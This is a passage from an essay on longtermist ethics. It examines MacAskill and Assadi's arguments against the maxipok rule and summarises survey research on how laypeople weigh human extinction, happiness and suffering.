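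They separate two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and *K*₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we act. If we count a catastrophe as worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. In the paper's example, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse. The first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the net effect is a loss of 4 units. Under maxipok, only the first term counts.

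MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy, one of which is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually become nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. The contented future is perhaps an even better counterexample, because its people are kind to one another and have no wish to improve.

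Another defence of maxipok is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a similar limit. If the solar system's resources were already supporting a huge number of beings in agony, ten times as many would be far worse. But if badness has no limit and goodness has a low one, even a very small risk of vast suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. Suppose a pleasant civilisation around one star is already near the upper limit. A future that used every star system for suffering could then be 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, and a probability of more than one in 10²² would be enough to make survival bad in expectation. Someone who defends maxipok this way could end up having to favour extinction.

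The third defence is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly every other use we are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If half the galaxies flourished and half were contented, the future would be worth 55, well away from both clusters. They add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should expect a spread of values, unless the stakes are much higher if it is true.

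In Forethought's series on better futures, MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, but that the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the chance is exactly 80% and a surviving future is worth 10 out of 100, the future has an expected value of 8. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10, while doubling the quality of surviving futures would raise it to 16.

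Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, which summarises the argument, think it argues against too strong a version of the rule. One objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and suggests asking how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. The same reader proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that permanently move us away from the best futures might leave less than 10% of the value. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so following maxipok would already mean avoiding them. Another reader points out that rival countries could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent.

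These are fair points about how to use the rule. If losing art and science would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value, it is right to avoid that loss, as maxipok recommends, when the alternative is a good chance of flourishing. But the weaker form of Dichotomy still puts contentment and torture in the same cluster, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

### What people think about extinction and suffering

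Several surveys show how people without philosophical training weigh the things at stake, though no survey can settle which moral theory is right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the first difference or the second was greater. Those who chose the second, between 80% dying and everyone dying, found extinction uniquely bad.

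In a British sample of 1,251 people, divided among five versions of the question, only 23% did so in the basic version. The share rose to 50% among those reminded of the long future survivors might have, and to 77% among those told that this future would be better than today in every way. In an American sample of 855, the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the basic and utopian versions, they were 37% and 77%.

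People therefore care a great deal about how good the future would be, but it is less clear what they want it to contain. Participants given the utopian version read that the future would have much less suffering and much more happiness, but also that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. They may have been regretting the lost happiness, the lost culture or both. A survey about the contented future would need another version in which humanity survives happily but loses its knowledge and culture.

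Caviola and colleagues studied how people weigh happiness against suffering, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall, which suggests that they give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share the person-affecting view that adding happy people is neutral. Less sensibly, they preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average welfare.

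Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study that found much more extreme attitudes. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and nobody would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. The sample was tiny, though, and someone might refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking the resulting world would be worse.

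The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the larger study supports giving priority to preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings. That is reasonable if such futures are likely enough, but a weight slightly above 1 would not reverse our gamble, which required a weight of more than 8. The average answers may also be unstable. In the *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a public review of the research, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the result about creating new people, because he expects the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose.

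In the most recent study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said yes, as did 70% of 143 people in China. In each sample, between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

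Participants thought painful extinction was worse than painless extinction, but on average they thought painless extinction was bad too. This is evidence that most people are not negative utilitarians. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Much of that progress would also disappear in the contented future, but nobody would die in pain, and there would still be future generations to protect.
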